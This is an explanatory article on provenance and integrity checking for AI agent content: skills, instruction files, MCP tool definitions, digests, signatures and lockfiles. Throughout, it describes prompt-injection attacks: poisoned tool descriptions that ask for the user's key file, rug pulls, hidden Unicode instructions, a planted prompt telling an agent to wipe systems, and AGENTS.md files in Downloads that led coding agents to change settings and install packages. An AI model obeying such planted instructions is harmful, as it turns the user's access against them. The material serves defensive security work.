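# Provenance and integrity anchoring for content that AI agents act on

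## Agent instructions as supply-chain content: the basic concepts

Provenance and integrity anchoring means publishing fingerprints, keys and signed statements about content so that recipients can check who released it and whether anyone has changed it since. Distributors of software packages have long done this. AI agents are programs in which a language model reads text and then acts through tools such as a command shell or a web browser. They create the same need to check plain text, because much of what they read is instructions, many of them written by strangers.

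A developer who wants an agent to fill in PDF forms might find a skill for this on a public marketplace. A skill is a folder of instructions with a main file named SKILL.md and often a few scripts. To install it, the developer copies the folder to where the client looks for skills. The client is the program around the model that loads content and runs tools. The next time it starts, the client adds the skill's name and description to the model's context. When the developer asks for help with a form, the client loads the rest of SKILL.md, and the model reads an instruction to run one of the scripts and runs it. The script can access the developer's files, network connection and saved credentials because the agent's session already had access to them.

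Installing a skill therefore adds no new privilege, but according to *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), it gives the skill authority to direct an agent that already has the user's privileges. The researchers examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and found evidence that half could run shell commands, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could access credentials. Most of these skills are presumably harmless, but the people who wrote them have considerable power over other people's machines.

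Some people publish malicious skills. *SKILLLITE*, a 2026 paper on auditing skills, recounts a case described in June 2026 by CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security team, in which attackers used a skill named "DeepSeek-Claw" to trick developers and agents into running malicious installation steps. The paper also cites a survey of 98,380 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious. That number is a minimum, because the surveyors ran only the 4,287 skills that a first screening had marked as suspicious. Pandey and colleagues' scanner flagged about one skill in twenty, but they have not yet reported how many of those verdicts human reviewers uphold, so the true rate is uncertain.

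### What agents load

Agent content is any text or file that an agent loads and may act on. The simplest kind is the instruction file in a code repository, such as AGENTS.md. According to the format's website, AGENTS.md is a README for agents, and more than 60,000 open-source projects use it. A typical file gives the commands for installing dependencies and running tests, and a few style rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a counterpart called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's documentation explains that Claude Code reads these files at the start of every session, that teams share them through version control, and that one file can import others, up to four steps deep. According to Anthropic's support pages, Claude Code passes the text to the model as a user message directly after the system prompt. A colleague's file therefore arrives in the same role as what the user types.

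Skills load in stages. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the client loads the name and description of every installed skill at startup (about 100 tokens, or word fragments, for each), so the model receives a skill's description even if the skill is never used. The client loads the body of SKILL.md when a task needs the skill, and the other files only as needed.

Tool definitions come from servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard by which agents connect to tool servers, and a client that connects to one asks for a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema for the inputs, along these lines:

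```json
{
  "name": "find_invoice",
  "description": "Look up an invoice and return the amount due.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "number": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["number"]
  }
}
```

The model decides from this text whether and how to call the tool. Suppose the server's operator adds a sentence to the description telling the model to put the contents of the user's key file in the number field. The next invoice lookup may then send the key to the server, even though no code on the user's machine has changed. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server may change its tool list over time and should, but need not, notify clients that subscribe to such changes. Security researchers call a harmful change made after approval a "rug pull".

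Manifests are machine-readable files that describe what a package, server or agent contains and where to find it. An MCP server has a server.json, which lists the server's name, its package location or web address, and the arguments for starting it. Plugins have a plugin.json. In August, *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) presented this plugin format, which bundles skills and server settings in one folder. An attacker who can edit a manifest doesn't need to write instructions, since pointing the client to a different package is enough.

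Agent cards serve a similar purpose between agents. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which lets one agent delegate tasks to another, an operator publishes a card at a fixed path on its domain, giving the agent's name, abilities, addresses and login methods. A routing agent reads the card's list of abilities when it decides where to send work, so the list is advertising aimed at a model. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, remarks that the examples in that list are closer to product copy than to documentation.

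Agent content also includes prompts and tool results. Prompts include the system prompt, in which an operator sets out an agent's role and limits, and persona files such as SOUL.md in the agent program OpenClaw. Tool results are whatever a tool returns, such as a weather report, a database row, or the text of a web page. Most tool results are created only when the agent requests them, so nothing exists in advance to compare them with.

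### Fingerprints, signatures and places to publish them

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called the digest. *Cryptographic hash function*, an entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, requires that nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a given digest, or two inputs that share one. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing one letter of a SKILL.md file gives a quite different digest. But a digest doesn't show who computed it, and an attacker who can replace a file on a website can usually replace the digest printed next to it.

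A digital signature ties content to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and uses it to compute the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. This protects the authenticity and integrity of the content, in the terms of NIST's *digital signature*, but keeps nothing confidential. It also leaves open whose key it was. A certificate closes that gap by bringing in a third party: a certification authority, which the verifier already trusts, signs a public key together with its owner's identity, as NIST's *public key certificate* sets out. The verifier then depends on how carefully the authority checked that identity. (Sigstore, a signing service for software, issues certificates that expire within minutes.)

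The Domain Name System (DNS) translates internet names into numeric addresses. A domain's owner can also attach free text to the name in a TXT record. The 1987 standard left the meaning of this text open, as APNIC's *The joy of TXT* (2023) recounts, and a 1993 document formalised the "key=value" style that many records follow. IETF's *Domain Control Validation using DNS* (2026) describes how online services often ask customers to prove control over a domain by placing a particular string in the DNS. A publisher can also put a digest or a public key there. An anchor is such a value, stored where a verifier can compare it with the content received.

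Ordinary DNS answers carry no proof of origin, so an attacker on the network path can forge them. With DNSSEC, a domain's owner signs its records, the operator of the parent domain vouches for the owner's key, and so on up to the DNS root. This protection works only if the owner signs the records and the resolver, the server that looks up the name, checks the signatures. *DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC)* (Hoffman, 2023) estimates that fewer than 10% of website domains are signed and that resolvers validate about a third of queries. A draft replacement with the same title (Hoffman, 2026) repeats both estimates almost word for word, so they may well be older than the draft.

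Package registries such as npm and PyPI host packages under names that belong to particular accounts, and keep metadata for each version, including digests. The MCP Registry holds only metadata, which points to packages hosted elsewhere or to servers on the web. It ties each server's name to a GitHub account or domain that the publisher has proved they control. According to Model Context Protocol's description of the registry, scanning server code is left to the package registries and to the marketplaces that reuse the registry's data.

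An append-only log is a public record that an operator can add entries to, but nobody can alter or remove an entry without leaving evidence. Certificate authorities already record website certificates in such logs, so a domain's owner can discover a certificate that nobody at the domain requested. Logging makes an entry hard to hide but does not show that it is legitimate.

### Four questions about a piece of text

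People who ask whether they can trust a skill or a tool definition often run together four separate questions.

1. Are these the bytes that the publisher released? A digest settles this, provided that it reached the verifier by a route the attacker does not control. The property at stake is integrity.
2. Who released them? A signature gives evidence, as does control of a domain or of a name in a registry.
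3. How did the publisher produce them? Here the evidence is an attestation, a signed statement that might identify the source repository and the build system. Provenance covers this question and the question of who released the content.
4. Is it safe to obey them? Someone has to read the text, test it or restrict what the agent can do.

An incident from July 2025 shows how much the last question differs from the others. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that users install as an extension to the editor Visual Studio Code. An attacker used an overly permissive access token in the extension's build configuration to commit code to the project's open-source repository. AWS acknowledges in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that the release process then automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. The code contained a prompt telling an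 AI agent to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and delete cloud resources, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*.

That release would have passed all three checks. Its bytes were the ones AWS had released, and AWS's bulletin gives their SHA-256 digest. AWS was the publisher. An accurate attestation would have traced the extension to AWS's own repository and build. Evidence about who wrote and approved each commit might have exposed the intruder, but evidence that the right system had built the right repository would not have. Obeying the prompt could still have wiped a customer's machine, although AWS found that a syntax error had kept the malicious code from running.

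Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *AI Identity* that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what the agent will do. The author's own account of a skill is not much help either. The SKILL.md format has an optional header field for tools that the skill may use, but the field pre-approves those tools and does not restrict the skill to them. Of the 6,061 skills whose headers Pandey and colleagues could parse, only 770 declared anything in this field, and 59% of those understated what their files could do.

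The first three questions still matter, because an answer to the fourth is of little use without them. A reviewer who judges a skill safe has judged one particular sequence of bytes, and the verdict applies to a copy on another machine only if its bytes are the same. Users who know the publisher also know whom to hold responsible and whose later releases to treat with suspicion. In the Amazon case, customers could also use the digest to identify the bad release.

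### How text differs from ordinary software

A SKILL.md file takes effect when a model interprets it, whereas a processor executes a program by fixed rules. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out that the model treats the file's text as trusted context. A skill can therefore do harm without malicious code. *MalSkills* (2026) reports that a skill's malicious logic is often not concentrated in its scripts, and that the risk may emerge only when an analyst considers several files together. For example, a skill might contain an instruction to include the local configuration in a report and a script that uploads reports. Each looks innocent alone, but if the configuration holds passwords, the two together steal them, and a scanner that examines only the script would find little wrong.

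One clean trial does not show that a skill is safe either. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so a reviewer who tries a skill once sees only one of its possible effects.

A one-word edit can reverse an instruction, as when "not" is deleted from "do not deploy without approval", and the file will still look the same at a glance. The effect of subtler edits is less clear. Anthropic says that the wording of a CLAUDE.md file affects how reliably Claude follows it, but gives no measurements for single words. Comparing digests reveals any edit, even a corrected comma, but not whether the edit was harmful.

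A package manager such as npm can record the exact version and digest of each dependency and check them at later installations, but much agent content is distributed without one. A CLAUDE.md file comes with the rest of a repository, an agent card comes from a web server, and people copy skills between repositories and edit them in place. The formats do little to replace the missing checks. The header of a SKILL.md file has six defined fields, none of them for a digest or a signature. An author could put either in the free-form metadata, but clients may not look for it there. Kirschner lists publisher identity, provenance and signatures among the things that the plugin format leaves to others. Even when a registry is used, it may cover only part of the content. For example, the MCP Registry's entry for a remote server gives an address, and when the client requests the tool definitions that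 the model will read, they come from that address rather than from the registry.

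## List what the agent reads and who could alter it

Digests and signatures protect only the content that someone has thought to check, so the first step is to inventory what the agent reads. The inventory has one row for each piece of text that can reach the model or determine what the client runs. Some rows are easy to miss because the client gathers much of this text without asking the user.

### Taking the inventory

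A running session is a better starting point than the repository, since the two often differ. Claude Code's /memory command lists the instruction files it loaded for the session. A hook, a script that the client runs at a set moment, can also log each file as it loads, according to the software project Plannotator. Some of these files may lie outside the project. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* that since September Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md files where it finds no CLAUDE.md, in the working folder and in every folder above it.

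According to Anthropic, Claude Code reads configuration from a .claude directory in the project, including settings, hooks, skills, rules and subagents (helper agents with their own instructions). It reads the user's defaults from another .claude directory in the home folder. It also reads "auto memory", notes that Claude keeps from a user's corrections. These notes have no outside publisher and change between sessions. If a hostile web page steers one session, text from that page could end up in notes that later sessions read.

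Each part of a plugin gets its own row. *Claude Code Memory* notes that a plugin can include agents and hooks as well as skills and MCP servers. Anything a listed file refers to also needs a row, such as an imported file, a script, or a package the agent should install.

For each row, the inventory records five things:

1. The source, precisely enough that another person could fetch the same bytes. This means a file path and commit, a package name and version, or a web address. "The marketplace" is too vague.
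2. The publisher, if there is one who could confirm having released the content.
3. When the client loads it: at the start of every session, when a task calls for it, or in the middle of a run.
4. Whether fixed bytes exist before the run, so that somebody can review them and record a digest.
5. What the agent may do after reading it.

The last entry should record everything the agent can do in the session, not just what the item's stated purpose requires. The model reads everything in one context, so text from one source can change how the agent uses a tool from another. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a weather server whose tool description includes an instruction to blind-copy an outsider on every email. The weather server never uses the mail tool itself, and the logs show only an ordinary email. If a session can send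 email, the inventory should therefore list a weather tool in that session as able to affect email.

### One coding agent, row by row

Suppose a developer maintains a billing application with Claude Code. The project has a CLAUDE.md file, and its repository includes a skill for release notes that a colleague wrote. The developer copied another skill, for PDF forms, from a marketplace. A local MCP server, installed from npm, queries a test database. A remote MCP server, run by an error-tracking company, fetches error reports. The agent can edit project files freely but must ask before running most shell commands.

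| Item | Source | Publisher | When it loads | Fixed bytes before the run? | What the agent may do after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md | Project repository, at a commit | The team | Start of every session | Yes | Edit project files, call any connected tool, request shell commands |
| Release-notes skill | Project repository, at a commit | A colleague | Description at start, body on use | Yes | The same, and publish releases, because release sessions hold a token for that |
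| PDF-form skill | Folder copied from a marketplace | A marketplace account | Description at start, body on use | Yes, in the copied folder | As for CLAUDE.md, and run the skill's scripts with the developer's rights |
| Local server: package | npm | An npm account | When the client starts the server | Only if the configuration fixes the version | The model doesn't read it, but its code runs with the developer's rights |
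| Local server: tool definitions | The running package | The same npm account | On connection | Usually, inside the package | As for CLAUDE.md |
| Remote server: tool definitions | The company's web address | The company | On connection, and after changes | No | As for CLAUDE.md |
| Remote server: error reports | The company's database | Often none | During the run | No | As for CLAUDE.md |

The five items have become seven rows because the parts of a server need different answers. If the start command in the local server's configuration fetches the newest version from npm, the developer may run different code on Tuesday from the code a colleague reviewed on Monday, so Shen and colleagues advise pinning a version. The developer can't do this for the remote server, because its operator decides what definitions to send each time.

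The company sends the error reports, but outsiders can write part of the text, so treating the company as the publisher doesn't establish who wrote it. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, researchers at the security firm Tenet used a fake bug report to get coding agents to run a test package.

A row for the client itself is also worth adding, because a tampered client can skip every check. On 29 October 2026, a backdoored copy of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) relays a statement from an Anthropic employee that the company's own channels were unaffected. Two developers could therefore have installed nominally the same version on the same day and got different programs, so the source column should name the marketplace as well as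 the version.

### Attacker positions

Once the inventory shows where each item comes from, the next step is to work out who could change it. It helps to describe attackers by what they control. Their skill and motives matter less, because a signature check gives the same result against any attacker who controls only the web host.

| Position | What the attacker can do | What this position alone does not allow |
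|---|---|---|
| Network path | Alter unencrypted traffic between client and server, and forge DNS answers that DNSSEC does not protect | Altering HTTPS traffic when the client checks certificates |
| Web host | Replace files, the digests printed beside them and remote tool definitions, for everyone or only for chosen victims | Signing as the publisher, if the key is kept elsewhere |
| Registry account | Release a new version under the publisher's real name | Replacing an old version, where the registry forbids overwriting |
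| DNS account | Point the domain at another server, obtain a web certificate for it and replace any anchors in its records | Signing with the publisher's key, or changing a package at a registry |
| Build system | Insert text between the reviewed source and the release, so that the result carries a genuine signature and attestation | Hiding the change from someone who compares the release with the source |
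| Signing key | Sign any content in the publisher's name | Delivering that content to anyone |
| Log operator | Leave out entries, or show different versions of the log to different people | Forging the publisher's signature |
| Look-alike publisher | Release content under a similar name, with a valid account, domain and key of its own | Changing anything under the real publisher's name |
| Real publisher | Release anything, with every credential in order | Changing a copy that a user already holds |

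Attackers can combine these positions, and one may lead to another. Someone who controls the DNS account can redirect the domain's email as well as its website, and may then be able to reset the password of a registry account that uses an email address at that domain. An attacker with a stolen signing key still needs a way to deliver content, perhaps through the web host. In one scenario from Shen and colleagues, an attacker buys a trusted server's domain after its registration lapses, and every client that used the old server connects to the attacker's server.

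An attacker does not always need a convincing look-alike, because the files an agent reads may point to names that anyone can claim. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that researchers who scanned the websites of large companies found 120 files, written for AI agents, that pointed to packages or domains nobody had registered.

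The real publisher is the hardest case because any change they make passes every check of origin and integrity, as the Amazon Q release did. The publisher may be a dishonest maintainer, or a stranger who took over the project from an honest one.

In the billing example, anyone who controls the web host or the DNS account can alter the remote tool definitions, as can the real publisher. Until the developer copied the PDF-form skill, its real author or anyone who controlled the marketplace account could have altered it, and a look-alike could have replaced it. Now only someone who can write to the developer's disk can change the copy. Copying improves security here, but the developer will miss any later fixes.

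### Tool poisoning and the rug pull

Tool poisoning means placing harmful instructions in a tool's description, as with the invoice tool that requested the contents of a key file. The user may never see the full description. Shen and colleagues point out that an attacker can also hide instructions using invisible Unicode characters, so a user who opens the description might still miss them.

Parameter titles, default values and the list of required inputs reach the model along with the tool's description, so they are at risk too. Shen and colleagues call the wider attack "full schema poisoning" and cite researchers at the security company CyberArk, who added an extra field to a tool's schema and got the model to follow the instructions in it. The inventory should keep the whole definition as the server sent it, because a record of only names and descriptions would miss this attack.

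As one defence, Shen and colleagues propose that clients strip imperative verbs from descriptions before the model reads them. This seems hard to do well, because an honest description should contain sentences like "Look up an invoice and return the amount due", which is made of imperatives. They also suggest that clients reject unexpected fields, which is more practical because a program can check fields against an allowed list without judging what the text means.

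*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) uses "tool poisoning" in a second sense, for a tool that poses as a trusted one. In the table above, this would count as the work of a look-alike publisher.

An integrity check can reveal a rug pull, where the definition is poisoned after approval, if someone kept the approved version. It will not find poison that was there from the start. A rug pull can happen even if the publisher is honest. Shen and colleagues describe a calculator server that passes review and, six months later, starts asking for cloud credentials because an attacker has taken over the maintainer's account.

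Bhatt and colleagues explained in 2025 that standard clients often tied approval to a tool's name or identifier, or to a single session. These clients did not compare the full definition with the approved one on each call, so a server that kept the name and version could change the rest without triggering a new approval request. In March 2026 Shen and colleagues still wrote that current MCP clients do not alert users to a changed definition. They named no clients or versions, and clients change quickly, so this may or may not be true of a particular client. Users can easily test their own by setting up a harmless server, approving its tool, changing a word in the tool's description and reconnecting. If the client calls the tool without requesting approval again, it has the weakness. Users should repeat the test with a change to a parameter's description, and again after major updates to the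 client.

A client that passes can still miss a rug pull. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, a tool called "Daily Wallpaper" at first only fetches pictures. Weeks later its code also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads what it finds, with the name and version unchanged. If the definition is unchanged too, comparing definitions won't reveal the change. For a local server, a digest of the package would at least show that the code had changed. For a remote server, the client has access only to requests and replies, and the operator can change anything else on the server. Signed tool definitions, which Bhatt and colleagues propose, would show who changed the definition, but in this case the signer may be the attacker.

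### Instructions with no publisher

The attackers described so far all held some position between a publisher and a user, but an incident from October 2026 did not fit this pattern. Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reports in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that its software stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing a known malicious npm package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, and nobody knew how the file had got there.

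A web page could plant a file that an agent later reads, because it can start a download without a click and choose the file's name and contents. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) summarises tests by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved such a file by default without asking, though they showed a notification, while Brave asked first. Operating systems stop a downloaded program from running until the user approves it, but they have no such rule for text files, which were harmless until agents began to read them.

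Forever Security's researchers then tested two agents. They opened OpenAI's Codex in a folder containing the attacker's own file and gave it an ordinary task. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that Codex changed its settings and then installed the package in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these runs used a harmless stand-in that opens a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. They tested Claude Code with a CLAUDE.md file they wrote themselves, in which they asked for a settings change that would send the agent's requests and the user's login token to a server they controlled. Claude Code complied about 50% of the time.

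The two rates aren't directly comparable because the files and goals differed, but the researchers did find Claude Code much harder to fool. It normally asks the user to approve a change like this and often refuses one that looks wrong. The file's style also mattered. The attacker's file was 13 kilobytes of dull engineering guidelines with the harmful part inside, whereas a short request to install a package gets refused, according to Markovic.

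The damage can also outlast the session, because Codex's changed settings apply to the whole computer. The attacker's command runs in every later session, whatever project the user opens. One text file has added a local MCP server. Cornelißen advises users to check their settings for unknown servers, and comparing a new inventory with a saved one would also reveal it.

A digest would not have exposed the planted file, because no publisher has released a value to compare it with. A missing signature would prove little, since most legitimate AGENTS.md files are unsigned too. The client first has to decide whether a file in this location may give instructions at all.

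Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder that it trusts, but it trusts the Downloads folder once the user has worked there. Forever Security estimates that about half of its customers run a coding agent in that folder. The user's trust in the folder extends to whatever arrives there later, a weakness similar to that of a client that approves tools by name.

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. It is, but the design could change so that clients ignore instruction files in folders that browsers write to, or ask again when a new one appears in a trusted folder. Until then, a team can allow instructions only from the root of a repository on its list and from the user's own configuration directory, and forbid starting agents in Downloads or any folder beneath it.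 The ban includes subfolders because Claude Code also searches the folders above the one where it starts.

A model may obey files that a rule about instruction files does not cover, so a repository from a stranger needs a row that covers every file in it, including those not written for agents. The Hacker News (2026) described an attack in which an ordinary README recommended a security-checking script. When a user asked the agent to test the project's security, it read the README and ran the script, which launched the attacker's program. Claude Code warns users about untrusted folders when it finds certain configuration files, but a README does not trigger this warning.

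## Fix the exact content with a digest

A developer who has reviewed the PDF-form skill or the invoice tool can record its digest and check later copies against it. For a single file, this takes one command. Tool definitions and folders need more care. Two programs can produce different bytes for the same definition or folder without any tampering, so whoever records the digest and whoever checks it must first agree on which bytes to hash.

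### One form for a tool definition

JSON allows an object's fields to appear in any order, with any amount of whitespace between them. If a library update caused a server to send the invoice tool's fields in a new order, a digest of the raw message would change even though the tool had not. The usual remedy is canonicalisation, which means converting the data to one agreed form before hashing it. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines such a form for JSON. It is informational rather than an internet standard, but several proposals for protecting tool definitions rely on it.

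The scheme removes the space between elements and sorts the fields of every object, including nested ones. It keeps lists in their original order, writes each number in one fixed way and encodes the result as UTF-8. Here are two copies of the invoice tool:

```json
{"name": "find_invoice",
 "description": "Look up an invoice and return the amount due.",
 "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
                 "properties": {"number": {"type": "string"}},
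                 "required": ["number"]}}
```

```json
{"inputSchema": {"required": ["number"],
                 "properties": {"number": {"type": "string"}},
                 "type": "object"},
 "description": "Look up an invoice and return the amount due.",
 "name": "find_invoice"}
```

Both have the same canonical form, a single line:

```json
{"description":"Look up an invoice and return the amount due.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"number":{"type":"string"}},"required":["number"],"type":"object"},"name":"find_invoice"}
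```

The bytes are now identical, so SHA-256 gives both copies the same digest. If the server changes "due" to "paid", that one-word change in the canonical line produces a completely different digest. In *MCP Tool Drift*, Spinov ran a similar test with a short script. The digest of a tool called read_file began with c0a76d25 before and after Spinov reordered the tool's fields. When Spinov added a hidden instruction to the description, the script reported a change and exited with an error.

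Sorting fields with an ordinary JSON library, as Spinov did, doesn't quite give the RFC 8785 form. Sharif (2026) notes in *MCPS*, a draft proposal for signing MCP messages, that JavaScript writes the number 1.0 as 1 while Python keeps it as 1.0. RFC 8785 always gives 1. In *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of agents, the result depends on how the number was written beforehand.

RFC 8785 sorts field names by their UTF-16 code units, but Sharif's draft cites RFC 8785 and then specifies sorting by Unicode code point. The two orders are the same for ordinary letters except in some names that contain emoji, so two programmers could compute different digests for the same definition. *Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class* (2026) treats such mismatches as a security problem in their own right.

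It therefore helps to store the method's name beside the digest, as the software library *assay-core 3.9.1* does. Implementers should also test their code against the sample data in RFC 8785, because examples elsewhere can be misleading. *Tool Signing Specification v1* (2026), for instance, prints a sample tool's canonical form, but the digest in its signed example is that of an empty input, evidently a placeholder.

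RFC 8785 also forbids two fields with the same name in one object, and a verifier should reject any definition that has them. Otherwise, if a definition had two "description" fields, one program might hash the second while another passes the first to the model.

### One digest for a folder

A skill's digest has to represent many files. One method is to hash each file, list every path with its file's digest, sort the list, and hash that. If the list is a JSON object, the canonical form above takes care of the sorting:

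```json
{"SKILL.md":"<digest>","reference/fields.md":"<digest>","scripts/fill_form.py":"<digest>"}
```

The digest needs to cover the files' paths as well as their contents. If a program joined only the contents and hashed the result, an attacker could move lines from the end of one file to the start of the next without changing the digest.

Line endings are a common source of false alarms. Windows traditionally ends a line with two characters and Linux with one, and Git can convert between them when it copies files out of a repository. Two developers with the same commit may then get different digests. Converting every file to one style before hashing would make the digests match, but the extra Windows character can stop a shell script from running, so two scripts that behave differently would share a digest. It is safer to hash the raw bytes and configure Git not to convert these files.

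Unicode causes a similar problem in file names. The letter "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and some file systems change one into the other. The simplest rule is to allow only ASCII paths in a skill. The rule should also forbid two names that differ only in capitalization, because Windows and macOS normally treat them as the same file.

A symbolic link points to another path. If the hashing program records only where the link points, someone can change the target's contents without affecting the digest. If it follows the link, it may hash a file outside the skill, and the digest will then vary from machine to machine. Few skills need links, so an installer can reasonably refuse them.

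An added file can do as much harm as an edited one. When a Python script imports the standard module json, Python looks first in the script's own folder, so an attacker who adds a file named json.py there can run code without editing any existing file. A checker has to list the folder again each time, because it would miss the new file if it only checked the files on its saved list. Seal, a file format described in *Your AI Agent's Plugins Are Not Verified. Seal Fixes That*, stores a digest for every file in a plugin and flags added and removed files as well as changed ones.

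### What the digest has to cover

A digest can still match after a harmful change if it doesn't cover the content that changed. In *hardened-mcp-server*, the developer jkelly-dev1 made eight harmful and three harmless changes to a set of five tool definitions and compared 20 ways of hashing them. Digests of the name alone caught none of the harmful changes. Digests of the name and description, which are roughly what an approval dialog shows, caught one or two, and digests of the whole object caught six or seven. Because jkelly-dev1 chose the changes, these counts don't predict how often each method would fail in practice. The ranking is more reliable, because each wider digest includes everything in the narrower ones.

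A new MCP option lets a schema specify that the client should copy an argument into an HTTP header. Adding this option to a schema was one of the changes that a description-only digest missed, because the description stays the same. In jkelly-dev1's example, the argument is an access token, which every proxy on the route could then read.

Some published recipes have gaps of this kind. The basic version in *Tool Fingerprinting*, a guide from the MCP server library FastMCP, hashes the tool's identifier and input schema and treats the description as optional. It is meant to detect schema changes between releases, and it would miss a new request for the user's key file in the invoice tool's description. Spinov's script includes the description but omits the title and annotations (hints about the tool's behaviour), a gap Spinov says they would attack first. According to Sharif's abstract, the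 signatures cover the full tool object, but Sharif's procedure also omits the title and annotations.

In 120 calls to two models, jkelly-dev1 found that most changes to the omitted fields made no measurable difference. One exception was a new parameter whose default value was an outside web address. Claude Opus 5 refused the task in all six trials, while GPT-5.6 Terra called the tool in all six but never filled in the address. A client's developer can't know which model a user will choose, so the safest course is to hash the whole definition. The client should do this before its MCP library parses the message, because jkelly-dev1 found that the standard Python library drops fields it doesn't recognise.

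In jkelly-dev1's test, removing invisible characters and merging look-alikes before computing the digest eliminated one false alarm, but it also hid an attack that used invisible characters to make a description display in a different order from the one the model reads. Sorting the fields did not hide the attack.

For skills and servers, much of what matters lies outside the main file.

| What is hashed | What can still change unnoticed |
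|---|---|
| Tool name | The description, the schema and everything else |
| Name, description and input schema | Title, annotations and output schema |
| Whole tool definition | The server's code, and any document elsewhere that the schema refers to |
| SKILL.md | Scripts and reference files |
| Whole skill folder | Packages that the scripts download, and permissions set in the client |
| Server's start command | The package, if the command asks for the newest version |

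LangChain's *fingerprint_mcp_server_config* is an example of the last row. It hashes a server's configuration so that the client can tell whether to ask the user again, but the hash would not change if an unpinned package had a new release. The record therefore needs an exact version and a digest for each dependency.

Permissions need the same treatment. A skill's header may list tools to approve in advance. A digest of SKILL.md covers that list but not what the user has allowed in the client's settings. Bhatt and colleagues include required permissions in the signed tool definition. They also suggest adding a digest of the server's interface description, which would change if the server began accepting a new kind of request. It wouldn't reveal new code behind the old interface, such as the wallpaper tool's search through the user's documents.

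### Lockfiles and version chains

A lockfile, such as npm's package-lock.json, records the versions and digests a project has accepted. For skills, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes skill-lock.json, which stores each skill's version, digest, capabilities and dependencies. A further digest of all the entries reveals accidental damage to the file, but it doesn't protect against deliberate edits because anyone who changes an entry can recompute it.

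Teams usually keep the lockfile in the repository, where reviewers can see that a digest has changed and ask why. But in the billing project, the agent can freely edit project files. A malicious skill could contain instructions to change a script and then update the lockfile to match. The check should use the lockfile from the last reviewed commit, and the agent should not be able to approve a new lockfile.

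A lockfile shows what a project accepts now, whereas a version chain also fixes the order of the releases. Each release has a small record that includes the digest of the record before it:

```json
{"skill":"pdf-form","version":"1.2.0","content":"<folder digest>","previous":"<digest of the 1.1.0 record>"}
```

If someone alters the record for version 1.1.0, its digest no longer matches the one stored in the record for 1.2.0. Updating the stored digest changes the digest of 1.2.0, and so on up to the newest record. So a user who has saved only the newest digest can detect a change anywhere in the history. A user who approved 1.1.0 can check that 1.2.0 follows from it. Git links its commits in much the same way.

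The chain doesn't prevent a bad release, since anyone who can publish can add a record with the right "previous" value. They could also create two different successors to 1.1.0 and send them to different users. Both chains would be valid, and the users would discover the difference only by comparing their newest digests.

### A lockfile and log for agent instructions

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes a working system that combines several of these parts for agent definitions, skills and similar files. The paper reports that 10.1% of the configuration files it tracked on GitHub were exact copies shared between independent repositories, and presents this as evidence that agent instructions spread by copying. However, about four-fifths of the files behind that figure were ordinary build workflows, so the rate for agent instructions could be quite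 different.

The system keeps a SHA-256 digest for every item in a central registry. At installation it hashes the fetched content and stops if the result differs from the registry's digest. It then records the item in the project's lockfile and stamps the file with an HMAC, a digest computed from both the content and a secret key, so an attacker without the key can't produce a valid stamp.

By default, though, the system derives this key from the lockfile's own path. Madatha acknowledges that any process running as the same user can read the key and forge a stamp, so the default detects merge errors and accidental edits but not forgery by such a process. This is a serious limit for coding agents, because the commands they run usually have the user's rights. An organisation could use a protected signing key instead, but Madatha has not yet built that option.

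The third part is an audit log with one line per change. The paper calls the log hash-chained, but in its procedure each line's hash covers only that line's content. Someone could delete a line, and every remaining line would still match its hash. They could also edit a line and recompute its hash, which requires no key. To form a real chain, each line would need to include the hash of the previous one, and someone would have to keep the newest hash where an attacker couldn't rewrite it.

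In Madatha's tests, the installer rejected all ten files that had been altered after the registry recorded their digests. Madatha notes that this confirms only that a hash check detects a changed hash.

The system also measures how similar a prompt is to its reviewed version by dividing the number of distinct words the two versions share by the number that appear in either. It treats a score of 0.80 or more as low risk. Adding one new word to a prompt with 100 distinct words gives 100/101, or about 0.99, so an added "not" would count as low risk. The score may help a reviewer decide which changes to read first, but only the digest detects every edit.

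### The first copy

A digest recorded at review detects any later change to the content it covers, but it doesn't show whether the reviewed copy was safe. If that copy already contained invisible instructions like those examined in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026), later checks will still pass as long as the content is unchanged.

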